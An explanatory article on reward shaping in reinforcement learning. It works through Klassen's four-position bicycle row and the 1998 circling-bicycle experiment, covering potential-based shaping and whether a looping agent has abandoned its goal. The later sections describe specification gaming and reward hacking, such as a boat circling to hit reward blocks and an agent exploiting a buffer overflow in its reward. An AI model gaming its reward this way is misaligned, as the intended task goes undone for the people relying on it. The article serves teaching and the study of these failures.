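# Whether an agent that loops for shaping reward has abandoned the intended goal

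## Reward shaping and the bicycle that rode in circles

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It receives a number, the reward, after each action, and training adjusts it so that its actions bring in more reward over time. Designers choose the reward so that an agent that collects a lot of it will also do a useful job, such as winning a game or steering a vehicle to an address. When the job is long and the reward comes only at the end, designers often add rewards for signs of progress along the way, which is called reward shaping. Sometimes the agent then settles into a loop that earns the extra reward again and again, and it never finishes the job. Commentators often say that such an agent pursues the extra reward in place of the intended goal. Whether they are right depends on what "goal" means here and on how the agent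 stores what it has learned.

### A task with four positions

A very small task introduces the vocabulary. It comes from Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on a paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. A bicycle is in one of four positions in a row, with a goal just beyond the right-hand end. At each step it moves one position left or right, except that from the leftmost position it can only move right. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move, except the move from the fourth position into the goal, which earns 100 points and ends the ride.

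The bicycle's position is the state, and a move is an action. In this task a move always succeeds, but in general an action may have several outcomes, each with its own probability.

The return is the sum of the rewards over time. A bicycle that starts at the far left and rides straight to the goal has a return of −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. Designers usually discount later rewards, which means that they multiply each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

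return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the same ride has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 72.9, or about 70.2. Discounting gives early reward more weight than late reward and keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. Klassen sets γ to 1 in this example so that a point counts the same whenever it is received.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. "Always move right" is a policy. So is "move right from the first position and left from the second", which moves the bicycle back and forth between those positions forever and loses a point with each move. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's, whatever the starting state. Here, the optimal policy is to always move right. A policy is optimal only relative to a particular reward, so if the designer changes the reward, a different policy may become optimal.

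A tabular agent keeps what it has learned in a table, with one entry for each pair of state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking that action in that state and choosing well from then on. Once training has brought the entries for the four-position task to their correct values, the table looks like this:

| Position | Value of moving left | Value of moving right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (no such move) | 97 |
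| 2 | 96 | 98 |
| 3 | 97 | 99 |
| 4 | 98 | 100 |

The agent chooses an action only by looking up the row for its current position and taking the action with the larger number. No entry in the table represents the goal itself. Training carries information from one row to another, because the value of moving right from position 2 depends on the values at position 3, but only along moves the agent has tried. Nothing the agent learns in one position carries over to another just because the two look almost identical to a human observer.

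### Why designers add a bonus

At the start of training, the table holds no useful numbers, so the agent has to find the goal by accident. If it chooses between left and right by tossing a coin, it needs n² moves on average to get from the far end of a row of n positions to the goal, which is 16 moves for Klassen's row and 10,000 for a row of a hundred positions. Until it arrives, every move loses the agent one point, so the reward doesn't indicate which direction is better. In tasks with more dimensions, an agent acting at random may not reach the goal in a practical amount of time.

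The designer usually knows something that would help, such as that right is the correct direction. Klassen's example of a shaping reward is a bonus of 3 points for each rightward move short of the goal. With the bonus, such a move earns 2 points while a leftward move still loses 1, and the agent can detect the difference after a few tries.

The base reward is the reward for the task itself (the 100 points and the penalty for each move). *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calls this the "environmental reward" and treats its design separately from that of any shaping reward added afterwards. The agent receives only the sum of the two, the given reward, as a single number. For example, when a rightward move earns 3 points of shaping reward and a 1-point penalty for moving, the agent receives only the total of 2.

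The word "shaping" comes from animal training. Scientific American's *What is operant conditioning and how does it explain driving dogs* quotes the psychologist B. F. Skinner's description, from 1953, of how to get a bird to touch a spot with its beak. The trainer first feeds the bird for turning slightly towards the spot, then withholds food until it moves towards the spot, then feeds it only at closer and closer positions, and at the end only when the beak makes contact. Skinner's trainer stops paying for each stage once the bird has mastered it, so a bird that kept turning its head to and fro would soon go hungry. Klassen's 3 points, by contrast, stay on offer for as long as the bicycle keeps moving. He uses the example as a warning, since under this reward it is better for the bicycle to go round in a circle than to go to the goal. (Potential-based shaping, which makes a step back cost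 what a step forward earned, avoids the trouble.)

### The experiment of 1998

Something similar had already happened in a much larger simulation. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set out to teach an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They began with balance alone, then moved on to what they describe as a composite problem, keeping the bicycle upright while driving it to a particular place.

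At each time step the agent received the angle and turning speed of the handlebars, and the angle, speed and acceleration of the bicycle's tilt. It then chose one of nine combinations of how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight to one side. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998), an article in the Danish magazine *Kvant*, describes the balancing stage. The agent's only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over, after which the simulation returned it to the same starting point. In one training run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres. On average, an agent fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds, when the experimenters stopped the training.

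The learning rule was Sarsa(λ). Its name lists the five items that each update needs: the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the next action. After every step the algorithm computes an error,

error = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the stored value of the action just taken, r is the reward that followed, and Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the next action in the next state. A positive error means that things went better than the stored value predicted, and the algorithm raises that value by a fraction of the error. The λ stands for a fading record of recent choices, so that actions from several steps back also receive a share of the credit or blame. This matters on a bicycle, where the move that caused a fall may lie well before the fall itself.

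Suppose the agent in Klassen's row has a learning rate of 0.5, λ = 0.95 and no discounting. All its entries start at zero, and it reaches the goal for the first time by riding straight there. The last move produces an error of 100, which raises the value of moving right from position 4 by 50 points, from position 3 by 47.5, and from position 2 by about 45, so a single arrival raises values along the whole route.

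For the balancing task, Randløv and Alstrøm divided the range of possible measurements into 3,456 boxes, so that the bicycle was in exactly one box at any moment. The learner they describe as a neural network had no hidden layers and only one active input at a time, so each weight belonged to one box and one action. This made the network equivalent to a table with 3,456 × 9 = 31,104 entries. In *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, which reports a later experiment on the same task, Randløv says the values were stored in a look-up table. The complete system for riding to a target had two networks, one for balance and another for steering, so the comparison with a table is safest for the balancing part.

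Randløv also reports the reward for balancing in that later experiment: −1 when the bicycle falls and 0 at every other step, with γ = 0.99. A fall 100 steps away then counts only about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, and a bicycle that never falls gets the highest possible return, 0. The return improves the longer the agent stays upright, so the reward matches what the designer wants very closely.

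Riding to a target 1,000 metres away was harder to express as a reward. In their first attempts, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the target and did not punish it for driving away. The agent kept its balance and rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In the passage that Klassen reproduces, they attribute the circling to their own design: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

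On a circle far from the target, a bicycle spends about half of each lap getting closer and the other half getting further away. The agent received a bonus for approaching and no penalty for retreating, so each lap earned a net reward even though it ended where it began. At about 2.8 metres per second, the speed of the balancing rides, a lap of this size takes between 45 seconds and just under two minutes.

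### How far the bicycle fits the argument

In their remark about the reinforcement function, Randløv and Alstrøm observe that circling earned reward, but they do not prove that it earned the most reward available, which is what "optimal" requires. A bicycle heading straight for the target would have collected the bonus along the entire route, instead of on half of each lap. Which ride earns more reward depends on how long the circling can continue, how much reward the target gives, and how steeply future reward is discounted. Some of the circling may also have been poor steering by an agent that had learned little besides balancing.

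There are reasons to doubt that this learner would have found an optimal policy in any case. Mathematicians have proved that certain tabular methods reach the optimum, but only under strict conditions. A lecture handout from DTU Compute (2025), a department of the Technical University of Denmark, lists them for Q-learning, a close relative of Sarsa. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and its learning rate must shrink over time so that the sum of the rates is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite. Randløv and Alstrøm report a learning rate of 0.5. If the rate stays there, the sum of squares grows by 0.25 at every update, without limit. The boxes also limit the agent, because it must treat alike all the tilts and handlebar angles that share a box. Randløv acknowledged in the Danish article that the guarantees held under narrower conditions than one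 would like, and that "sooner or later" could mean a very long wait.

The optimal tabular agent is therefore an idealization of the learner in Copenhagen. It is useful because it rules out the easiest explanation of the loop, that the agent is only half-trained and more training might cure it. An agent that circles because circling is the optimal policy for the reward it receives has made no mistake that further training on that reward could correct, so any complaint about its behaviour has to rest on something other than such a mistake.

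### Intended goal, given reward, behavioural objective

Whether an agent that loops for shaping reward has abandoned its goal depends on the standard used to judge it. The intended goal is what the designer wants the agent to bring about, whether or not any reward expresses it. In the riding experiment, that was a bicycle at the target. The given reward is what the agent receives during training, which in this experiment included a bonus for approaching the target and no matching penalty for moving away.

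According to Randløv, the designer sets the reward so that an agent that manages to maximize it will solve the task. The designer has to make sure that this is true. It was true for balancing, but Randløv and Alstrøm had no such assurance in the first riding experiments, because the agent could also get reward for laps that led nowhere. The Danish article gives another example, an agent that runs a factory machine and acts to lower the temperature when it climbs too high. Randløv remarks that the agent is indifferent to the temperature in itself, which matters to it only because very high temperatures have brought punishment in the past. By the same reasoning, the target would matter to the bicycle agent only to the extent that getting nearer to it had brought reward.

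The behavioural objective is the goal that best explains what a trained policy does, including in situations outside its training. An observer infers it from the policy's behaviour alone, without consulting the designer's wishes or the reward. Behaviour often fits more than one goal. In Klassen's row, a bicycle that always moves right might be trying to reach the goal or just to move right, and an observer could only tell which by moving the goal to the left end and watching. The objective of a bicycle that circles is at least as hard to infer, because its behaviour fits both "collect the bonus for approaching the target" and "ride in a circle near the start".

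When a reward is well designed and training succeeds, the intended goal, the given reward and the behavioural objective usually coincide, so "the agent's goal" can refer to any of them without causing confusion. In the case of the circling bicycle, they diverge. Nobody disputes that the bicycle did not reach the target, but an agent can fail to reach a target while still pursuing it. Which of the three does a circling agent fail to pursue?

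## Why the loop is the best policy for the reward given

The given reward is the easiest of the three standards to check because the check is arithmetic. For Klassen's row of four positions, the calculation takes a few lines, and its result depends on the discount factor.

### What a lap is worth

With the bonus, a move right that doesn't reach the goal earns 2 points and a move left loses 1. A lap of one move right and one move left returns the bicycle to where it started, with a net gain of 1 point. Without the bonus, the same lap loses 2 points.

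If γ = 1, a bicycle that rides straight from position 1 to the goal collects 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 points, and one that makes ten laps on the way collects 116. Each lap adds a point, so any plan that ends at the goal can be improved by adding another lap, and a bicycle that never finishes collects points without limit. Klassen's remark that circling beats going to the goal is about this undiscounted case.

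Discounting puts a price on delay. Let L be the value of making laps forever, measured at a position where the next move is rightward. The bicycle receives 2 points at once and loses 1 point a step later, and after two steps it has the same prospect before it again, now multiplied by γ²:

L = 2 − γ + γ²L, so L = (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²).

To lap from position 4, the bicycle must first move left, which gives a reward of −1 and takes it to position 3. Lapping from there is worth L, so moving left is worth −1 + γL. Entering the goal is worth 100.

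| γ | L | Turning back at position 4 | Entering the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.79 | 4.21 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 50.75 | 49.25 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 100.75 | 99.25 | 100 |
| 0.996 | 125.75 | 124.25 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 500.75 | 499.25 | 100 |

Laps earn half a point per step on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, the whole future has about the weight of 100 undiscounted steps, so looping is worth roughly 50 points. At 0.999, the weight is about 1,000 steps, so looping is worth roughly 500 points.

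A bicycle at position 4 that makes one lap before entering the goal gains 2γ − 1 from the lap but receives its 100 points two steps later, which reduces their discounted value by 100(1 − γ²). The lap gains 0.98 and loses 1.99 at γ = 0.99, but gains 0.998 and loses only 0.20 at γ = 0.999. After the lap, the bicycle is back at position 4 with the same choice, so if one lap increases the total discounted reward, the next one does too. The gain and loss are equal when 100γ² + 2γ − 101 = 0, which gives γ ≈ 0.99504, and looping is better than entering the goal when γ is above this value.

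A designer could stop the loop at γ = 0.999 by giving 500 points for reaching the goal. At γ = 0.9999, turning back is worth about 4,999 points, so the goal reward would have to be 5,000. A larger goal reward raises the threshold of γ above which looping is the best policy, but doesn't eliminate it.

### The best of all policies

A comparison of two plans doesn't prove that either is the best one available. The proof uses an equation that Richard Bellman published in 1957. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, write it as

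Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, b).

Here Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability, and the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow it. In Klassen's row every move succeeds, so the sum has only one term. For γ = 0.999, this table solves the equation:

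| Position | Value of moving left | Value of moving right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (no such move) | 503.747 |
| 2 | 502.244 | 502.250 |
| 3 | 500.747 | 500.750 |
| 4 | 499.250 | 100 |

For example, the entry for moving left from position 4 equals −1 plus 0.999 times 500.750, the larger entry in the row for position 3. An agent that takes the larger entry in each row moves right from positions 1, 2 and 3 and left from position 4. It rides to position 4, the last position before the goal, and then shuttles between positions 3 and 4 forever. The ride out earns 2 points three times before the first loss, so laps between positions 1 and 2 are worth about 3 points less to a bicycle that starts at the far left.

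No other table solves the equation. Suppose two tables did, and let d be the largest difference between their entries. The immediate rewards on the right-hand side are the same for both, so the two right-hand sides can differ only in the discounted term, by at most γd. Each table equals its own right-hand side, so d is at most γd. Since γ is below 1, d must be zero.

The loop is therefore optimal, meaning that no policy earns more than 503.747 points from position 1. Singh and colleagues note that every problem of this kind has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state, so the agent doesn't need to count its laps or remember anything else.

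### How a table learner gets there, and how it fails to

An agent in training knows neither the rewards nor the effects of its actions in advance. Q-learning makes up for this with an update after each move:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b)].

The bracket is the right-hand side of Bellman's equation, computed from the single outcome the agent has just observed, and α is the learning rate. The DTU handout lists three conditions for convergence. First, the learning rates for each entry must have an infinite sum, because otherwise the entry could move only a limited distance from a wrong starting value. Second, their squares must have a finite sum, because otherwise the randomness of recent outcomes might never average out. A rate of 1/n at the nth visit satisfies both. In Klassen's row a fixed rate also works, because nothing there is random. Third, the agent must visit every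 pair of state and action infinitely often, so that no entry stays at an early guess.

*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) points out that these conditions depend on one another. The sum of a pair's learning rates grows only when the agent visits that pair, so if the agent gets trapped in one set of states, the entries for all other states stop improving.

In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) verified the convergence theorem for Q-learning in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a proof. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) derives from convergence that the policy of always taking the action with the largest entry becomes optimal in the limit. A Q-learner that meets the theorem's conditions at γ = 0.999 will therefore converge to the table above, and if it then follows that policy, it will move back and forth beside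 the goal.

Sarsa, the rule that Randløv and Alstrøm used, needs one more condition. Its update uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, which may be a random experiment, so the values it learns reflect the reward lost to its own experiments. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states and γ = 0.9. If the agent never experiments, one action in a certain state is worth 75.8 and another 74.9. If half of its actions are experiments, the first is worth 58.6 and the second 58.8, because the first leads to a state where a random move loses a lot of reward. Singh and colleagues prove that one-step Sarsa converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action but experiments less and less often. In Klassen's row, a Sarsa learner that never cut down on its experiments would sometimes ride into the goal by accident, so its value for turning back would settle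 below 499.

An agent that never experiments may settle into a loop that is bad even by the given reward. In the row with the bonus, suppose the agent always picks the largest entry in a table that starts with all zeros, with γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 1. From position 1 it moves right and records a value of 2. At position 2 both entries are zero, so it chooses at random and may go left. If it does, it loses 1 point but arrives at a position whose value is 2, so it records −1 + 0.99 × 2 = 0.98 for moving left, which is more than the zero for moving right. From then on it moves left every time it reaches position 2, and the entries for the loop climb towards their correct values of 50.75 and 49.25. The true value of moving right from position 2 is about 102, but that entry stays at zero because the agent never makes the move.

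From position 1, this bicycle gets a return of 50.75, while riding straight to the goal would bring 102.97. It looks much like the bicycle that shuttles at γ = 0.999, but it has failed to maximize its return. More of the same training wouldn't change its behavior, though a few random moves would break the loop. Agents that always pick the largest entry don't always get stuck like this. Singh and colleagues mention a world-class backgammon program that learned without deliberate experiments. But a loop by itself is no evidence that an agent has found the optimal policy, and checking whether it has requires computing what else the agent could have earned.

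### A bonus that laps cannot collect

The trouble with the 3-point bonus is that the bicycle keeps it when it rides back. The remedy of Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) is to assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to pay for every move from s to s′ the shaping reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potentials resemble heights on a hillside, in that the agent gains reward for climbing and loses it for descending. By the theorem, a policy is optimal for the base reward plus F exactly when it is optimal for the base reward alone.

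Klassen presents a proof that needs only Bellman's equation. Start from the equation for the original task and subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, add γΦ(s′) and take it away again inside the maximum. With E for the average over possible next states, the result is

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, b) − Φ(s′))].

The first three terms in the bracket are the base reward plus F, so the line is Bellman's equation for the task with shaping, and Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) solves it. The equation has only one solution, so these are the optimal values for the task with shaping. Within a state, shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from every action's value, so the best action stays the best. Shaping also subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every other policy, so a policy that falls 5 points short of the optimum before shaping falls 5 points short after it.

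Adding up the shaping rewards along a ride shows the same result. Each position between the start and the end adds its potential when the bicycle arrives and subtracts it when the bicycle leaves. The two terms have equal discounted weights, so they cancel. After N moves, the total is γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start), and the start is the same for every policy.

Bahrpeyma (2026) warns in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that it is too strong to say, as people often do, that a loop earns no shaping reward. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and an agent stands still in a state with a potential of −10. It earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 point of shaping reward at every step, which gives a discounted sum of 10 if it waits forever. An agent that immediately moves to a goal with potential 0 receives the same 10 points in one step, so the shaping gives the agent no reason to wait.

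To repair the row, Klassen sets the potentials of the four positions to 0, 3, 6 and 9. Without discounting, a rightward move still earns a bonus of 3, but a leftward move now costs 3 on top of the usual 1 point. A lap pays 2 − 4 = −2, exactly what it paid before anyone added a bonus. If the goal has potential 0, the last move pays 100 − 9 = 91, and the optimal values change as follows:

| Position | Potential | Left, base reward | Left, with shaping | Right, base reward | Right, with shaping |
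|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (no such move) | (no such move) | 97 | 97 |
| 2 | 3 | 96 | 93 | 98 | 95 |
| 3 | 6 | 97 | 91 | 99 | 93 |
| 4 | 9 | 98 | 89 | 100 | 91 |

Moving right is 2 points better than moving left wherever the bicycle has a choice, with or without shaping. The repair also works at γ = 0.999, where the old bonus made the bicycle turn back. Taking a lap from position 4 before entering the goal now lowers the return by 2.20 points, with or without the shaping reward.

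A nonzero potential at the goal can change which policy is best. Klassen's slides give the goal a potential of 9, which doesn't matter in a row with one goal and no discounting, because every ride that finishes gains the same 9 points. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example where it does. An agent can end its episode in one of two states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99. Leaving that state would subtract its potential, but the episode ends on arrival, so the agent keeps it. Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends.

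Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that the potential form is necessary in a limited sense. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates the condition in full. If a shaping reward does not have the potential form, then there are some transition probabilities and some base reward for which no policy that is optimal with shaping is optimal without it. These need not be the transition probabilities and base reward of the task at hand.

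In Klassen's row, for example, no potential produces the 3-point bonus. For moves between positions 1 and 2 to earn 3 points rightward and nothing leftward, position 1 would need a potential of −3/(1 − γ²) and position 2 would need γ times that number. But for moves between positions 2 and 3 to earn the same, position 2 would need a potential of −3/(1 − γ²), which is a contradiction when γ is below 1. Yet at γ = 0.99, with a prize of 100 points, the optimal policy still goes to the goal. If the prize is lowered to 40 points, the optimal policy loops. A designer who knows the task in detail may be able to use an arbitrary bonus safely, but guaranteeing safety without that knowledge requires a potential.

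A designer can also use an arbitrary bonus temporarily. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an algorithm by Behboudian and colleagues that reduces the shaping reward during training until the agent learns from the base reward alone, much as Skinner's trainer stopped feeding the bird for stages it had mastered.

### A potential is a starting estimate

Potential-based shaping does not change the optimal policy, so any contribution it makes must come during learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) identifies that contribution exactly by comparing two Q-learners with the same learning rate. The first receives the base reward plus the shaping reward, and its table starts at zero. The second receives only the base reward, but each entry in its table starts at the potential of its state. If both make the same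 sequence of moves, every update changes both tables by the same amount.

The proof compares the errors that drive the two updates. For the first learner, the error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a).

The second learner's entries are larger by the potential of the state, Φ(s), so its error is r + γ max (Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′)) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s)), which is the first learner's error with the terms rearranged. The tables start exactly Φ(s) apart and each update changes both by the same amount, so the difference stays the same.

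Suppose each learner in the repaired row tries both moves from position 2 once before updating anything else, with no discounting and a learning rate of 0.5. The learner with shaping receives 2 points for moving right and −4 for moving left, so its entries change from 0 to 1 and −2, respectively. The other learner starts with 3 in both entries. When it moves right, it loses 1 point and reaches a position with an estimate of 6, so the error is 2 and the entry rises to 4. When it moves left, it loses 1 point and reaches a position with an estimate of 0, so the error is −4 and the entry falls to 1. Each learner's entry for moving right is now 3 points higher than its entry for moving left.

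An agent that chooses by the differences between entries will therefore behave the same way in both cases. The usual methods do this, including always taking the largest entry and taking it with occasional random exceptions. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence may not hold for neural networks with nonlinear layers, or for agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of the entries.

For a tabular agent, then, a potential is a first guess at how good each state is, and the best guess is the state's optimal value. Klassen observes that this choice would make learning easy, since every optimal value in the shaped task would be zero. In the undiscounted row, potentials of 97, 98, 99 and 100 would give every rightward move a reward of 0 and every leftward move a reward of −2, so the agent could choose correctly by looking one step ahead.

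Q-learning that meets its convergence conditions reaches the same values from any starting table, so the influence of a first guess fades with training. In the limit, the potentials leave only a constant offset in each state. The 3-point bonus enters every update for as long as training lasts, and the agent can keep collecting it, whereas the potentials add no extra return to seek. At γ = 0.999, the bonus changes the final choice at position 4, which no starting table could do.

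None of this guarantees fast learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily and direct exploration away from the useful parts of a task. Wiewiora gives a similar warning, based on earlier work on initial values. If the initial values are below the true values, the time an agent takes to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. If they are above the true values and actions have deterministic outcomes, the growth is only polynomial, because the agent tries something new whenever an outcome is worse than it estimated.

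A bad potential can also produce a temporary loop. Suppose a designer mistakenly gives positions 1 and 2 a potential of 50 and the other positions zero, with no discounting, a learning rate of 1 and an agent that always takes the largest entry. By Wiewiora's result, the agent behaves as if its table began with estimates of 50 for positions 1 and 2. If it tries position 3 once and turns back, its estimate for moving right from position 2 drops to −1. It then moves back and forth between positions 1 and 2 for about 25 laps, until its estimate for moving left from position 2 has also fallen below −1. Each lap lowers that estimate by 2 and loses 2 points of the given reward. While it loops, the agent fails both to maximize its return and to reach the goal, and further training corrects both failures.

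## What "in place of the intended goal" says, and about whom

At γ = 0.999, the bicycle in Klassen's row rides to the last position before the goal and then shuttles back and forth for the rest of the ride. Someone who reports that it pursues the bonus in place of the intended goal could mean that it had the goal and gave it up (the historical reading), that it would have reached the goal with sound shaping (the counterfactual reading), or that it does not do what its designer wants (the normative reading). The historical reading is false here. The other two are true, but they describe the design and the designer's wishes.

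### A goal held and then given up

Retellings of the 1998 bicycle experiment often describe the agent as "distracted", which suggests the historical reading. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues write in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* that the agent would get "distracted" and learn to ride in a loop. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues repeat the word in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). Both groups put it in quotation marks, so they may not mean it literally. A distracted driver has a destination, stops paying attention to it, and usually returns to it after a reminder.

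The agent in the row can have given up the goal only if it once had it. Before training, every entry in its table is zero and nothing favours the goal over any other place. Early training is a better candidate. Suppose the learning rate is 1, the agent takes the action with the largest entry except for a rare random move, and its first ride happens to go straight to the goal. It then records 100 for moving right from position 4. On the second ride it records 2 + 0.999 × 100 = 101.90 for moving right from position 3 and enters the goal again. On the third ride a random move takes it left from position 4. It records −1 + 0.999 × 101.90 = 100.80 for turning back, which is more than 100, so from then on it prefers to turn back whenever it reaches position 4.

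A log of these rides would show a bicycle that reached the goal at first and later stopped reaching it. Harutyunyan and colleagues saw a similar decline in a simplified version of the bicycle problem. Their agent started in the top left corner of a 20 × 20 grid, with the goal in the bottom right corner, and received a bonus for every move right or down. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, its average performance got worse over time, and they describe it as "more and more disinterested in finding the goal". The decline happened because the agent could earn more by collecting bonuses than by reaching the goal. According to Behboudian and colleagues, the agent received 1 point for arriving and 1 point for each bonus. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent on the square next to the goal gets 2 points for entering it, while stepping away and back forever is worth about 50.

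So an agent's behaviour can change during training as the historical reading describes. But the reading also requires a change of goal, and it is hard to find anything in the row that could count as one. The agent receives the same reward and follows the same rule for choosing moves throughout, and its estimate for entering the goal stays at 100. Only its estimate for turning back changes, from an untested zero to 100.80. The early rides ended at the goal because the agent had not yet tried turning back.

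The trained agent also responds to a change of reward differently from how a distracted driver responds to a reminder. If the designer withdraws the bonus, each lap loses 2 points, but the entry for turning back at position 4 is still 499.25. Even with a learning rate of 1, an agent that always takes the largest entry needs more than 150 further laps before that entry falls below 100 and it rides into the goal. It does so because the losses have overwritten its table, not because it has remembered a destination.

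### What a better reward would have produced

With the potentials that Klassen uses to repair the row, the optimal policy moves right from every position, so the counterfactual reading is correct. Wiewiora also gives this reading. He warns that arbitrary shaping rewards risk "distracting the learner from the intended goals", and explains that the learner converges on a policy that is optimal with the shaping rewards but suboptimal for the original task. He is comparing one policy under two rewards, and doesn't attribute a goal to the learner under either. Ng, Harada and Russell, whose 1999 paper is the subject of Klassen's lecture, likewise write in their abstract of "bugs" in shaping procedures, which puts the fault in the procedure.

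A counterfactual of this kind compares two designs. If it were enough to show that the looping agent had the goal of reaching the end of the row, it would also show that a well-behaved agent had the goal of looping, since that agent would have looped if its designer had offered the 3-point bonus. Even without sound shaping, a lower discount factor or a larger prize would have brought the bicycle to its goal.

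Whether shaping is sound can depend on a proof that the agent never encounters. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any bonus into a potential. While the agent trains, it learns a second set of values from the negative of the bonus, and the designer uses those changing values as potentials. They claimed in 2015 that the optimal policy would stay the same if these values started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2020 that this was wrong and that some bonuses could make the agent converge on a suboptimal policy. The original experiments had not tested for this, so nobody had noticed. A designer who used the method in 2018 could reasonably have believed that the agent would end up with the right policy. Finding the error changed what people could say about the design, but it did not change any agent already trained with it.

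### Failure by the designer's standard

Behaviour that fits the normative reading is called specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The shuttling bicycle qualifies, because no policy collects more of the given reward and it never reaches the goal. Their own example is a boat in the video game Coast Runners. The intended goal was to finish a race as quickly as possible, but the agent also received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. This changed the optimal policy to going in circles and hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such cases to misspecification of the task and explicitly say that the learning algorithm is not at fault.

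The definition requires someone who intended an outcome, and the verdict can depend on that person's purpose. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a researcher who uses a task to test learning algorithms can treat a loophole as a good sign, since the algorithm has found a way to achieve its given objective. Someone who wants the job done sees the same behaviour as a problem. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one but flipped the red brick over instead. In an online discussion, one of the authors, from DeepMind, clarified that this case also involved a shaping reward, a fixed amount for grasping the red brick with its bottom face more than 3 centimetres up.

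Some unexpected solutions are welcome. Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, surprised experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place it on the same spectrum as the flipped brick and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two types of solution apart.

Even a reward loop can be what the designer wants. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried their method on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and compared it with a plain bonus for pushing the cart in the direction of the pole's lean. The plain bonus did less damage than it had in the grid. They explain that a cycle of reward can be good here, because the aim is to keep the episode going for as long as possible. (It still distorts the task a little. A pole held perfectly upright never leans, so it earns no bonus, although nothing could be better balanced.)

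The normative reading also has a mathematical form. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward, which the agent optimizes, with a true reward. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to poor performance by the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if an increase in its expected return can never reduce the expected true return. In Klassen's row, the reward with the bonus can serve as the proxy and the base reward as the true one. At γ = 0.999, the two policies compare as follows for a bicycle that starts at position 1:

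| Policy | Return with the bonus | Return from the base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ride straight to the goal | 105.7 | 96.7 |
| Ride to position 4 and shuttle | 503.7 | −1,000 |

Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return by almost 400 points and lowers the true return by more than 1,000. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two rewards rank policies differently, and policies may choose actions at random, then some change of policy raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other, unless one of the rewards is constant. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it doesn't change how policies are ranked.

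The definition doesn't mention what goal the agent had before or what it understands. Everyday words for such behaviour imply more. Krakovna and colleagues compare specification gaming to a student who copies homework to get the right answers. The student knows that the teacher wants the class to learn the material, and "gaming" suggests similar knowledge. The bicycle agent has no information about why its designer gave 3 points for moving right.

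*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an agent that discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function, a programming fault that lets data spill into memory reserved for something else. The agent can use the fault to get extremely high reward. The paper observes that from the agent's point of view, this is "simply how the environment works", and as valid a strategy as any other. The remark holds even if the agent has no literal point of view, because the update rule receives the reward only as a number, without any information about which points the designer cared about.

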